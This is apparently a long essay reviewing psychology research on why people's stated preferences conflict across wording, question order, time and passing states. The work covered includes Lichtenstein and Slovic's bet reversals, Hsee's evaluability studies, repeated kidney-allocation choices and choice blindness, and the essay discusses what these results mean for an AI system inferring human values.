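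| Import restrictions, March 1983 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| Oil supplies, mid-1983 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| Abortion, July 1983 | 25.0 | 22.0 |

People who were less certain showed the larger effect in five of the seven experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first. Krosnick and Schuman attribute that result to chance because it failed to replicate in three repeats of the abortion experiment and in the experiment on import restrictions.

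Their statistical test may understate the difference for Armstrong's purposes, because it compares odds rather than percentages. In the 1982 oil experiment, changing the order of the answers slightly more than doubled the odds that people would say the oil would soon run out, among both certain and uncertain people. The uncertain people were more evenly divided to begin with, so the same change in odds moved more of them to the other answer. Armstrong's claim is about how many answers conflict, and by that measure the uncertain group showed more conflict across the seven experiments, averaging 19 points to the certain group's 15, though chance could explain a gap that small.

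These experiments mostly compare strong and weak convictions about familiar subjects such as abortion. Krosnick and Schuman also describe an earlier study by Sudman and Swensen that comes closer to testing unfamiliar questions. People who had never heard or read about an issue were slightly more affected by the order of the answers than people who had already made up their minds. But people who held weak attitudes or rarely discussed the issue were no more affected than people who held strong attitudes or discussed it often. The small effect of unfamiliarity gives some direct support to Armstrong's expectation.

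Mixed feelings about an issue seem to matter more than unfamiliarity with it. Zaller and Feldman describe experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues on whether earlier questions influence later answers. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and also thought it very important, answers shifted by an average of 19 percentage points. Other people's answers didn't shift.

### Experience, novelty and difficulty

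If unfamiliarity causes conflict, experience should reduce it. John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) studied people's reluctance to trade away something they had just received, which makes their choice between two items depend on which one they were given. People with more trading experience were less reluctant, and a further experiment suggested that the experience itself was partly responsible.

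Bateman and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Design Contingent Valuation*, had people value unfamiliar goods repeatedly. The participants' answers became more consistent with standard economic theory, and the starting figure influenced them less. This conflicts with the experiment on the unpleasant sound, in which nine rounds of pricing left the gap between the groups intact.

Repeating a task can change more than how familiar it is. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals between choices and prices by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those participants became familiar with the task, but they also learned that inconsistency would cost them money. Even without penalties, practice at naming prices may teach people how to answer pricing questions without giving them a settled view of a new subject.

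Most of these studies vary novelty together with difficulty or weak conviction, though a question can have one of these features without the others. The question about the newly discovered village is unfamiliar but easy. Zaller and Feldman quote an interview with Vincent Sartori, who had definite views about the undeserving rich and about people who refuse to work. He couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he didn't know how much weight to give productivity. The question was difficult for him even though its subject was familiar and he cared about it. In studies that repeatedly ask people which of two patients should receive a kidney, people also change their answers more often when the choice is difficult.

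Researchers could isolate the effect of novelty by pairing unfamiliar questions with familiar ones that people find equally difficult and care about equally. They would ask the same people two wordings of each question, far enough apart that people are unlikely to remember their first answer. If the unfamiliar questions still produced more contradictions, novelty itself would be contributing. If the difference disappeared, Armstrong's expectation could still be right on average, but only because unfamiliar questions tend to be harder or matter less to people.

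## How wording and question order change answers

If Armstrong is right that conflicting answers aren't random, an observer should be able to read two versions of a question and predict which way the answers will shift. The form of the answer counts as part of the wording here, because choosing an option and naming a price for it are both ways of saying what it is worth. Psychologists have had their clearest success predicting how answers change between choosing and pricing.

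### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the idea on students in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), before they took their bets to a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The researchers expected people to focus more on the odds when choosing than when pricing, so they predicted that many would choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

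In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No money changed hands. Of these students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every single time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Two more experiments gave the same result less strongly. The percentages are shares of all the pairs of answers in each experiment:

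| Experiment | Chose safer bet, priced riskier bet higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary sales | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, imaginary purchases | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, real sales | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic had reason to expect fewer predicted reversals in the second experiment. People ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, and most of the overpricing was on the riskier bets. Sellers priced those bets $3.56 above their average value, while buyers offered slightly less than the average value.

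The second experiment also used 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features mattered. When the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, students chose the safer bet 73% of the time, compared with 34% when the safer bet had the larger loss. This difference in losses did not affect which bet they priced higher. The size of the possible win affected prices but not choices. In the pair that produced the most reversals, the riskier bet could win $9.20 or lose $2, while the safer bet could win $1.10 or lose 10 cents. The larger loss put students off choosing the riskier bet, and the larger win raised its price.

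The third experiment gave students a reason to answer carefully. After a student named a selling price for a bet, a roulette wheel produced an offer. The student received the offer if it was at least as high as the price, and otherwise played the bet. Asking for more than the bet was worth couldn't raise the offer and could only make the student miss a good one. Students made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last. They still reversed in the predicted direction far more often than in the opposite direction.

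Careless mistakes can also produce a lopsided result, so the asymmetry alone doesn't rule out noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the safer bet, and people misreport their preference 5% of the time when choosing between the bets and 30% of the time when pricing them. Then 23.5% of the pairs of answers will show the predicted reversal and only 8.5% the opposite one, even though nobody's preference changes.

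What noise can't explain is the asymmetry together with the other answers. In the first experiment, 51% of choices favoured the safer bet, but the safer bet got the higher price only 12% of the time. Let *p* be the probability that someone really prefers the safer bet, and let the four possible pairs of answers have these shares:

- *a*: chose the safer bet and priced it higher
- *b*: chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher
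- *c*: chose the riskier bet and priced the safer one higher
- *d*: chose the riskier bet and priced it higher

If the same preference lies behind both answers, and mistakes in choosing are independent of mistakes in pricing, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)]

The right-hand side comes to just over 0.29 in the first experiment. But *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half, so no value of *p* fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. The closest fit is when *p* is one half, and then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common however many mistakes people make.

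Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. Students rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they chose the safer bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't.

Random variation in choices may still contribute to the reversals. Collins and James (2015) attribute them to this variation combined with the difference between choosing and pricing. The 1971 test rules out only the simpler explanation that people have one preference and make random mistakes.

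### Where the reversal comes from

Economists had good reason to hope the effect would go away. If people's prices don't match their choices, a government that asks citizens what they would pay for cleaner rivers could fund projects that the same citizens would vote down. But the reversals persisted when David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with stronger incentives and stricter controls, although they had expected the effect to disappear or at least shrink a lot.

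In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated why people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Someone might choose the safer of two bets but price it at $4 and the riskier one at $7. They can then be offered a choice between each bet and a certain $5. If they take the riskier bet over the $5, and the $5 over the safer bet, their prices match their preferences, but those preferences are circular. If they take the $5 over the riskier bet, they overpriced that bet, and if they take the safer bet over the $5, they underpriced the safer one. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that the main cause was overpricing of the riskier bet, with some underpricing of the safer one. Circular preferences accounted for perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect.

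Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, doubted this diagnosis for two reasons. Participants' earnings had depended only on which bet they priced higher, so they had no reason to get the amounts right. And a fixed sum like $5 can reveal a circle only if it falls between the amounts at which that person would switch.

They also showed that noise in people's answers can produce circles. Suppose people choosing between two bets pick each one half the time, and both bets are on average worth the same certain sum to them, but their answers about the riskier bet vary more. When offered a slightly larger sum, they turn it down for the riskier bet 27% of the time and for the safer bet 7% of the time. Circles in the direction of the usual reversal will then occur in 12.6% of cases (0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5), and circles in the other direction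 in only 2.6% (0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73). A researcher could easily mistake this imbalance for a systematic preference.

Loomes and Pogrebna repeatedly asked 184 people the same questions about two bets. The riskier bet had a 25% chance of paying £50, and the safer one an 80% chance of paying £12. Each person chose between the two bets eight times, and between each bet and each of a range of guaranteed sums four times. They also valued each bet directly four times, by moving a slider to the sum they thought equally good. The instructions never mentioned buying, selling or a price.

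When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred each bet's value from people's choices between it and guaranteed sums, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the slider values, 118 people reversed, all but one in the usual direction. The riskier bet's average value was £6.55 by the first method and £18.32 by the second. The safer bet's averages were £8.18 and £8.87, so people slightly overvalued it too, which differs from the 1990 diagnosis.

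The most striking answers came from the 85 people who valued the riskier bet at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, and then chose the safer bet all eight times. An observer who knew which kind of question was coming could have predicted this conflict between their valuations and choices quite well.

### Judging one option or two

People's preferences can also reverse depending on whether they see the options together or separately, even when they give the same kind of answer. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 on average if it was the smaller one and about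 $20 if it was the larger.

The gap between $24 and $20 is weak evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The evidence is much stronger that seeing both dictionaries changed the comparison.

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore relies mostly on the cover, while a student who sees both can easily tell that one has twice as many entries.

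This explanation predicts that if a reversal occurs, the option that is better on the hard-to-judge quality will win when people see both, and the option that is better on the easy-to-judge quality will win when they see one at a time. Hsee tested this with two applicants for a programming job. One had an average grade of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY, while the other had a grade of 3.0 and had written 70. The participants were students at the university that had awarded the grades. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their ability to judge grades at 3.7 and experience with KY at 2.1. As predicted, people who saw both applicants offered the experienced one more, and people who saw only one offered more to the one with good grades. This time the result was weaker for people who saw both.

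Hsee could also make the reversal appear or disappear by changing how easy a quality was to judge. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with reversals of this kind and explained them the same way. This explanation even covers cases where one option contains everything in the other. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with those same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time.

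The explanation applies to fairness as well as to objects. In an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White that Hsee describes, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. Most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each when they compared the two settlements, but most rated the equal split higher when they judged each one alone. People can't easily judge whether $600 is a good settlement without knowing the alternatives, but they can easily see that $800 is more than $600.

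Most of these reversals can hardly be called contradictions. A student who sees the second dictionary learns that other dictionaries have twice as many entries as the first, and can then change their offer for the same reason that anyone does after looking round another shop.

New questions are especially prone to this effect, because the person has had no chance to learn what is normal. Suppose a survey says that the Neanderthal tribe uses 500 words. That number means very little alone, but it would sound impressive next to an ape that had learned 100 signs and small next to a human adult's vocabulary. If Hsee is right, an observer who knows which facts a person can't judge unaided could predict which way the comparison in a question would push the person's answer.

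### Moral dilemmas in positive and negative words

Moral dilemmas are closer to the questions Armstrong had in mind. A researcher can describe one action by the people it saves or by the people it leaves to die, as in the disease problem, and ask whether the action is right. McDonald and colleagues (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of published experiments on positive and negative wording and found that the wording shifted moral judgements on average. The estimated effect shrank but did not vanish when they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

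The spread of wording effects matters as much for prediction as their average. If the effects in different dilemmas followed a bell curve with a standard deviation as large as the average effect, wording would shift answers in the opposite direction in about one dilemma in six. Someone who always predicted the usual direction would still be right about most dilemmas, but would have less reason for confidence about a new one unless they knew what made some dilemmas differ.

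### The order of two questions

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one even when the wording of both stays the same. Wang and colleagues (2014) analysed national surveys in which two groups answered the same two yes-or-no questions in opposite orders. In one poll, the questions were whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. More people said yes about Clinton when they had answered about Gore first, and fewer said yes about Gore when they had answered about Clinton first.

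Wang and colleagues tested an equality that says how such shifts must balance. In words, the share of people who give the same answer to both questions doesn't depend on the order. Write *p*(*C*yes, *G*yes) for the share who say yes about Clinton and then yes about Gore, with the question that came first written first. The equality is

*p*(*C*yes, *G*yes) + *p*(*C*no, *G*no) = *p*(*G*yes, *C*yes) + *p*(*G*no, *C*no)

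A simplified version of the Clinton and Gore poll, with invented figures for 100 people in each group, shows how this works:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 51 | 56 |
| Only Clinton honest | 3 | 3 |
| Only Gore honest | 18 | 18 |
| Neither honest | 28 | 23 |

When people are asked about Clinton first, 54 call him honest and 69 call Gore honest. When they are asked about Gore first, those numbers rise to 59 and 74. But 79 people in each group give the same answer about both men, because asking about Gore first adds five people who call both honest and removes five who call neither honest.

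The equality comes from a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics but does not depend on anything quantum happening in the brain. The simplest version represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one on a flat sheet. Each question has a "yes" line and a "no" line at right angles to it. The chance of each answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line for that answer. Answering then turns the arrow onto the line for the answer given.

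Let θ be the angle between the two "yes" lines. Someone who has just said yes about Clinton will say yes about Gore with probability cos²θ. The two "no" lines are also θ apart, so someone who has just said no about Clinton will say no about Gore with the same probability. The probability of matching answers is therefore cos²θ, and it stays the same if Gore comes first, because the angle is the same in both directions. Versions with more dimensions lead to the same equality.

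The prediction is demanding because it follows from the structure of the model, with no numbers that a researcher could adjust to fit a survey. Wang and colleagues found that it held closely across the surveys they analysed. The equality constrains how the shifts balance but not whether Clinton's rating will rise or fall when his name comes second, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction. The derivation assumes that people learn nothing new between the two questions, apart from any effect of having answered the first.

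Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder replied that models with no quantum mathematics also produce the equality. Suppose, for example, that of every 100 people, 50 think both Clinton and Gore are honest, 22 think neither is, 24 think only Gore is, and 4 think only Clinton is. Everyone answers the first question truthfully. On the second, a quarter of them repeat their first answer and the rest answer truthfully.

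When Clinton comes first, six of the 24 people who trust only Gore repeat their "no", so they appear to trust neither. When Gore comes first, the same six repeat their "yes" and appear to trust both. One of the four who trust only Clinton also repeats the first answer, and so appears to trust both when Clinton comes first and neither when Gore does. This gives exactly the figures in the table. The same seven people give matching answers instead of mixed ones in both orders, so the equality has to hold.

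In the quantum model, answering the first question changes the person's state of mind, while in the repetition model, everyone has a fixed opinion of both politicians and some people don't report the second one. Both models can fit a very regular pattern, so finding one doesn't settle whether people formed a new view before their second answer or withheld one they already had.

The pattern Wang and colleagues found is also in opinions rather than preferences. A person can judge whether Gore is honest without wanting anything to be different. Their result gives a reason to look for the same balance in questions about what people would prefer, such as whether to give rights to Neanderthals and whether to give them to chimpanzees, but it can't show that the balance would be there.

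### Group effects and individual people

The experiments on single dictionaries and the surveys on question order compared different people, which leaves open a lot about how any one person's answers would vary. In the invented poll, 54% call Clinton honest when his name comes first and 59% when it comes second. At least three quite different populations would produce those figures:

- In one, 5% of people change from no to yes when Clinton comes second, and nobody else is affected.
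- In another, 30% change from no to yes and 25% change from yes to no.
- In a third, nobody has a settled answer. Each person has a 54% chance of saying yes in one order and a 59% chance in the other.

If each person could answer in both orders without the first occasion affecting the second, 5% of the first population would give conflicting answers about Clinton, as would 55% of the second and about 49% of the third. The group figures are identical for all three populations, so an observer can't use them to work out how many people would contradict themselves, or which ones.

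The experiments on bets are better evidence about individuals because each person both chose between the bets and priced them. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer bet over the riskier one three times out of three. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. His prices for the riskier bet varied, but they contradicted his choice every time.

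Even this pattern doesn't fit everyone. In the experiment where students named buying prices, 46 of the 66 reversed at a higher rate in the predicted direction than in the other, but 20 did not. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, 127 people chose the safer bet on all eight occasions, and 102 of them put a higher value on the riskier one. Predicting a reversal for all 127 would have been right four times out of five, but no one could have identified the other 25 in advance from the group's results alone.

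Loomes and Pogrebna could give each person the same choice eight times because they scattered it among many similar bets. People would be more likely to notice the repetition if the question were about living Neanderthals.

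## How answers change over time and after being asked

Suppose the woman's friend asks her about the Neanderthal tribe on Monday and again on Friday, in exactly the same words. She says yes the first time and no the second. The wording can't explain the difference, but at least four other things could:

- Her answer varies from moment to moment. Different thoughts happened to come to mind on Friday, and on Saturday she might say yes again.
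- She was in a passing state on one of the days, such as hunger or tiredness, and it affected what she said.
- Her view has changed in a lasting way, and she will go on saying no.
- Monday's question affected Friday's answer, perhaps because it got her thinking about Neanderthals or because she remembered what she had said.

Asking a third time helps distinguish momentary variation from lasting change. Suppose a person has a fixed 80% chance of saying yes each time she is asked. Her first two answers are then as likely to be yes followed by no as no followed by yes. She will switch back 80% of the time after the first sequence and 20% of the time after the second, which averages 50%. If her first two answers match, her third will differ only 24% of the time. So when answers vary from moment to moment, one switch makes another more likely, whereas a lasting change of view should make another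 less likely.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. They asked 288 people whether someone should make the sacrifice, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", and asked them again about a week later. They changed the characters' names the second time so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories.

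On average, 14% of people switched from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Those who switched moved by an average of 3.6 points, which is more than a small adjustment around the middle. Over half of people (54%) switched on at least one dilemma, and most of them switched on only one.

A week later, 241 of the same people answered for a third time. The odds of switching sides were almost five times as high for people who had already switched as for those who hadn't, which is what we would expect if answers varied from moment to moment. People's own explanations also fit this pattern, since only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for only 19% of the switches between the first two rounds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are often wrong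 about why they changed, so these reports are only a rough guide, and some of the switches may have been lasting changes of view.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Researchers can repeat a question many more times if they hide it among similar ones. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In their second study, they analysed the answers of 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

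In three of the repeated comparisons, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and people made their usual choice between 99.0% and 99.6% of the time. In the other three, people disagreed with each other and made their usual choice only 85.8% to 87.9% of the time. Presumably few had ever allocated a kidney, so the easy comparisons were about as new to them as the hard ones. This is good evidence that newness alone doesn't make people contradict themselves.

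The changes weren't accidental clicks. People saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the results either, because one of the easy pairs differed in five ways, just like all three hard pairs.

How close the decision was for each person mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to facts such as waiting time and years of life gained, then calculated how far apart the two patients in each pair were by those weights. Among the hard pairs, people changed their answers more often when the gap was smaller (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43).

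Some of these people may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case their changing choices didn't contradict each other. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility too and point out that such a person's way of deciding could be stable.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session again had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many violent crimes they had committed.

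Response instability, or how often people went against their own usual choice, averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the comparison. People were most consistent on the two comparisons in which seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the facts were evenly divided.

These percentages are lower than the rate at which two answers would conflict. If someone goes against their usual choice 6% of the time, two of their answers will differ 11% of the time (2 × 0.06 × 0.94). At 20%, they will differ 32% of the time. Group averages will be somewhat lower if a few people account for most of the instability.

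Keswani and colleagues found more instability when a comparison was close by the person's own standards and when the person's choices seemed to depend on more of the eight facts. Instability was also linked, more weakly, to taking longer to answer. They conclude that the instability is not just "random noise", because it is related to how people were making their decisions.

That conclusion is too strong, because random variation would produce the link with closeness by itself. Suppose someone gives a patient 0.2 points for each year of life that a transplant would add and 1.5 points for each child. Patient A would gain ten more years than Patient B. If they have the same number of children, A leads by 2 points. If B has one more child, A leads by only 0.5. In the model that Keswani and colleagues use to measure closeness, the chance of choosing A is

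1 / (1 + *e*^(−lead))

The person makes their usual choice 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, even though their weights never change. An observer can predict that the answer in the second case will be less stable, but not on which days it will differ.

Random variation could also contribute to the link with the number of facts people used. If someone cares only about waiting time but sometimes answers carelessly, a model fitted to their choices may give some weight to facts they ignored, making their way of deciding look more complicated than it is.

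### Unstable answers and unstable rules

People can change their answers without changing how they decide, as in the example above, but the reverse is also possible. If the same person came to count each child as 3 points instead of 1.5, they would start to favour B when B had one more child. But they would still choose A, as before, if A had more children and more years to gain. Someone who repeated only that comparison would not notice the change.

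Keswani and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a separate rule to each person's 60 choices in each session. The rule gave a weight to each fact about the patients. They used the rules from different sessions to predict the person's choices in 10,000 randomly generated comparisons. Model stability is how often the predictions from two of these rules match, after adjusting for matches expected by chance. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions increased, with a correlation of −0.12.

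They divided people into four groups by whether they were above or below the median on each measure, so "stable" here means more stable than the typical participant:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Rules fitted to each session | People | How their rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with few facts and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more facts, then narrowed in the same way |
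| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts and changed their weights a great deal |

Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of a person's rule, so two estimates can differ even when the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this problem by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions from the same simulated participant agreed on 88.6% of comparisons. Agreement was 79.6% for sessions from the same real person and 73.4% for sessions from two different people, so one person's choices on two days produced rules only a little more alike than those of different people.

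Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But their invented participants' answers had no momentary variation. A real person with constant weights and some momentary variation would also fall short of 88.6%. The same problem affects the four groups, because this variation makes the rules fitted to someone's answers less reliable. This may partly explain why the two kinds of stability were strongly related in the larger study, with a correlation of 0.65.

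Predictions over time give better evidence of lasting change. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on a person's choices in one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 people who were unstable in both ways, the model made more mistakes as time went on, at least when it was trained on the first, third or fourth session. Momentary variation could explain frequent mistakes, but not why they increased over time. Some of these people probably changed how they decided, though the study lasted only about eight days for those who finished it.

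The models were also less accurate for unstable people overall. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for those who were stable in both. Better training can't remove all of this error. If a person goes against their usual choice on a comparison 20% of the time, a model that always predicts their usual choice will still be wrong 20% of the time.

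### Why choices seldom show the reason for a change

Someone might take account of a patient's drinking in the first session and ignore it by the fifth. They may be tired of reading eight facts about every patient, or they may have decided, after seeing hundreds of cases, that drinking shouldn't affect who gets a kidney. Either explanation could produce the same choices.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that people who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired or may have worked out what they care about. They argue that an AI system should ignore a change caused by fatigue and follow one that comes from a person working out what they care about. An AI system trained only on choices can't distinguish the two. Unstable answers are just as hard to interpret. The people who give them might not have formed a preference yet, or they might think that each case deserves complicated thought of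 its own.

Asking people for their reasons would help, but what they report needs checking too. At the end of the last session, participants scored how much each fact had influenced them. Those with stable answers tended to report that more facts mattered than their choices suggested. They may have misjudged their own reasoning, or they may have considered several facts, one of which nearly always determined their answer.

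The study itself may have caused some of the narrowing. Anyone who attended every session made 300 choices about kidneys in little more than a week, whereas Armstrong's question was short and asked only once. People might not have simplified their rules if they had faced fewer choices.

### Hunger and other passing states

A temporary state can affect a person's answers until it passes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that some of their participants might have been tired, drunk or sitting next to a smelly bin during one of the rounds. Researchers have reported effects of all three on moral judgement, though other studies cast doubt on each of them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't record such states, so any effects would have looked like momentary variation in their results.

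Hunger is easier to study, because researchers can choose the time of day or ask people not to eat. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose fruit or junk food to receive a week later. They varied how hungry people were when they chose, and whether the snack would arrive at a time of day when people tend to be hungry. People's hunger when they chose significantly affected what they picked.

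The choices are hard to defend as consistent because the snack was to be eaten a week later. If people were going to eat it at once, hunger would be a good reason to want something different, and their preference would simply depend on whether they were hungry. But today's hunger will be gone by next week. Two people with the same tastes who expect to be equally hungry next Tuesday have no obvious reason to order different snacks merely because one of them has just eaten lunch.

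The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes a later experiment in which some people fasted for ten hours and others ate within two hours of the test. Both groups made choices such as five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. Hunger affected decisions about food and about other things. A hungry person has a good reason to want chocolate sooner, but it's harder to see why hunger should change how long they will wait for something they can't eat.

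If a temporary state affects many of a person's answers, an observer can learn about its effect without repeating the main question. In Armstrong's violin example, an AI system could notice how the time of day affected the prices the person put on other objects, and use that to interpret a single price for the violin. This would work only if the time of day affected all their prices in a similar way. Even then, it would not show whether the morning or evening price was closer to what the violin was worth to them.

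### Defending an answer one never gave

An earlier answer can affect a later one even if the person has misremembered it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed this with a trick clipboard. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a two-page survey that asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

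The statements on the first page were on a slip of paper lightly glued over another set. When people folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When they turned back, their marks were in the same place, but some of the statements now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

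The experimenter asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. People corrected a reversed answer, or said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, less than half the time. Those who corrected an answer usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of people accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

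Many participants also argued for the reversed answer. Hall and colleagues gave transcripts to three raters who didn't know the original answers. By the raters' unanimous judgement, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. At least some of these people had real opinions. The accepted reversals had moved answers by an average of 4.4 points, and people accepted 31% of the reversals of answers they had marked at either end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice a reversal.

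The failure to notice a swapped choice is called choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an earlier experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. When researchers secretly handed them the other photograph, some explained why they had chosen it.

Perhaps people noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people that nobody would judge their opinions, and by asking increasingly direct questions at the end. People could also easily say that they had misread a statement. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports a direct test of a related explanation, that a tendency to go along with social demands causes choice blindness. Like earlier researchers, the team found no support for this.

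It is less clear whether the new opinions, such as a reversed view of government surveillance, would have lasted, because Hall and colleagues told everyone about the trick at the end. They suggest that some people might have kept the new view if they hadn't learned the truth. Other studies offer some support for this, having found that choosing something makes people like it more and the rejected option less, though researchers dispute this.

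### Random first answers

These results bear on avturchin's worry that people might rationalise a random answer to the Neanderthal question. In the park, people defended marks that meant the opposite of what they had intended. If people can find convincing reasons for those, they can probably find reasons for an answer they picked by chance. A confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person held the view before anyone asked. This also applies to familiar questions, because people accepted reversals about issues in the news roughly as often as reversals of abstract principles.

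Armstrong's idealised map avoids the rationalising, because the person in it never has an earlier answer to defend. But a random answer would still be meaningless. If the woman would answer the friend's question by mentally tossing a coin, the map would record the result of the toss. An AI system would need to simulate her answer to the same question several times, in slightly different circumstances, to discover that it depended on chance.

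If the woman remembered her first answer and defended it, an observer who had only the answers she actually gave could miss a conflict. Hiding the question among dozens of similar ones works for questions about kidneys, but a survey with 60 questions about newly discovered human species would soon stop feeling hypothetical in the same way, and participants would have well-practised opinions by the end.

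### Whether later answers are better

Some cases support the commenter's suggestion to Armstrong that first answers might be the tainted ones, because people clearly improve their answers by thinking. For example, someone may first say that the tribe shouldn't have rights, then remember that this would let a zoo buy its children. They have noticed something that matters to them, and it would be perverse to discard their second answer because the first question prompted it.

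But later answers don't always come from better thinking. Most of the people who switched sides on the sacrificial dilemmas didn't report having reconsidered, and those who switched once were more likely to switch again. In the park, people gave reasons only for their later answers, but those reasons supported a position that had been introduced with a strip of glue. The people who gradually used fewer facts to allocate kidneys may have reached a clearer view or just been bored.

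Slower answers are no safer as a guide to a person's values. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. For one hard pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They may have been weighing the case more carefully, or they may have been unusually torn. An observer who trusted the slower answers would favour the patients these people chose less often.

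## What conflicting answers reveal that consistent answers do not

An observer who can't tell which of two conflicting answers to trust may still learn something from the difference between them. In Armstrong's violin example, some of the descriptions mention that the violin is "handmade", which is true, and the person's prices vary with this wording as well as with the time of day. Armstrong plotted the prices on a graph without listing them, so the figures in this table are invented:

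| Time of day | Plain description | Described as "handmade" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.5, 3.5 | 4.5, 5.5 | 4 |
| Midday | 4.5, 5.5 | 6.5, 7.5 | 6 |
| Evening | 6.5, 7.5 | 8.5, 9.5 | 8 |

The twelve prices average 6. To measure how much they vary, an observer can subtract 6 from each one, square the results and add them up, which gives 47. Someone who also knows the time and wording of each question can divide that total into three parts:

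- Time of day accounts for 32. The morning average is 2 below 6 and the evening average is 2 above it, so each of the eight prices from those times contributes 2².
- The word "handmade" accounts for 12. Prices average 5 without it and 7 with it, so each of the twelve contributes 1².
- The remaining 3 is noise. Every price is 0.5 away from what its time and wording predict, and 12 × 0.5² = 3.

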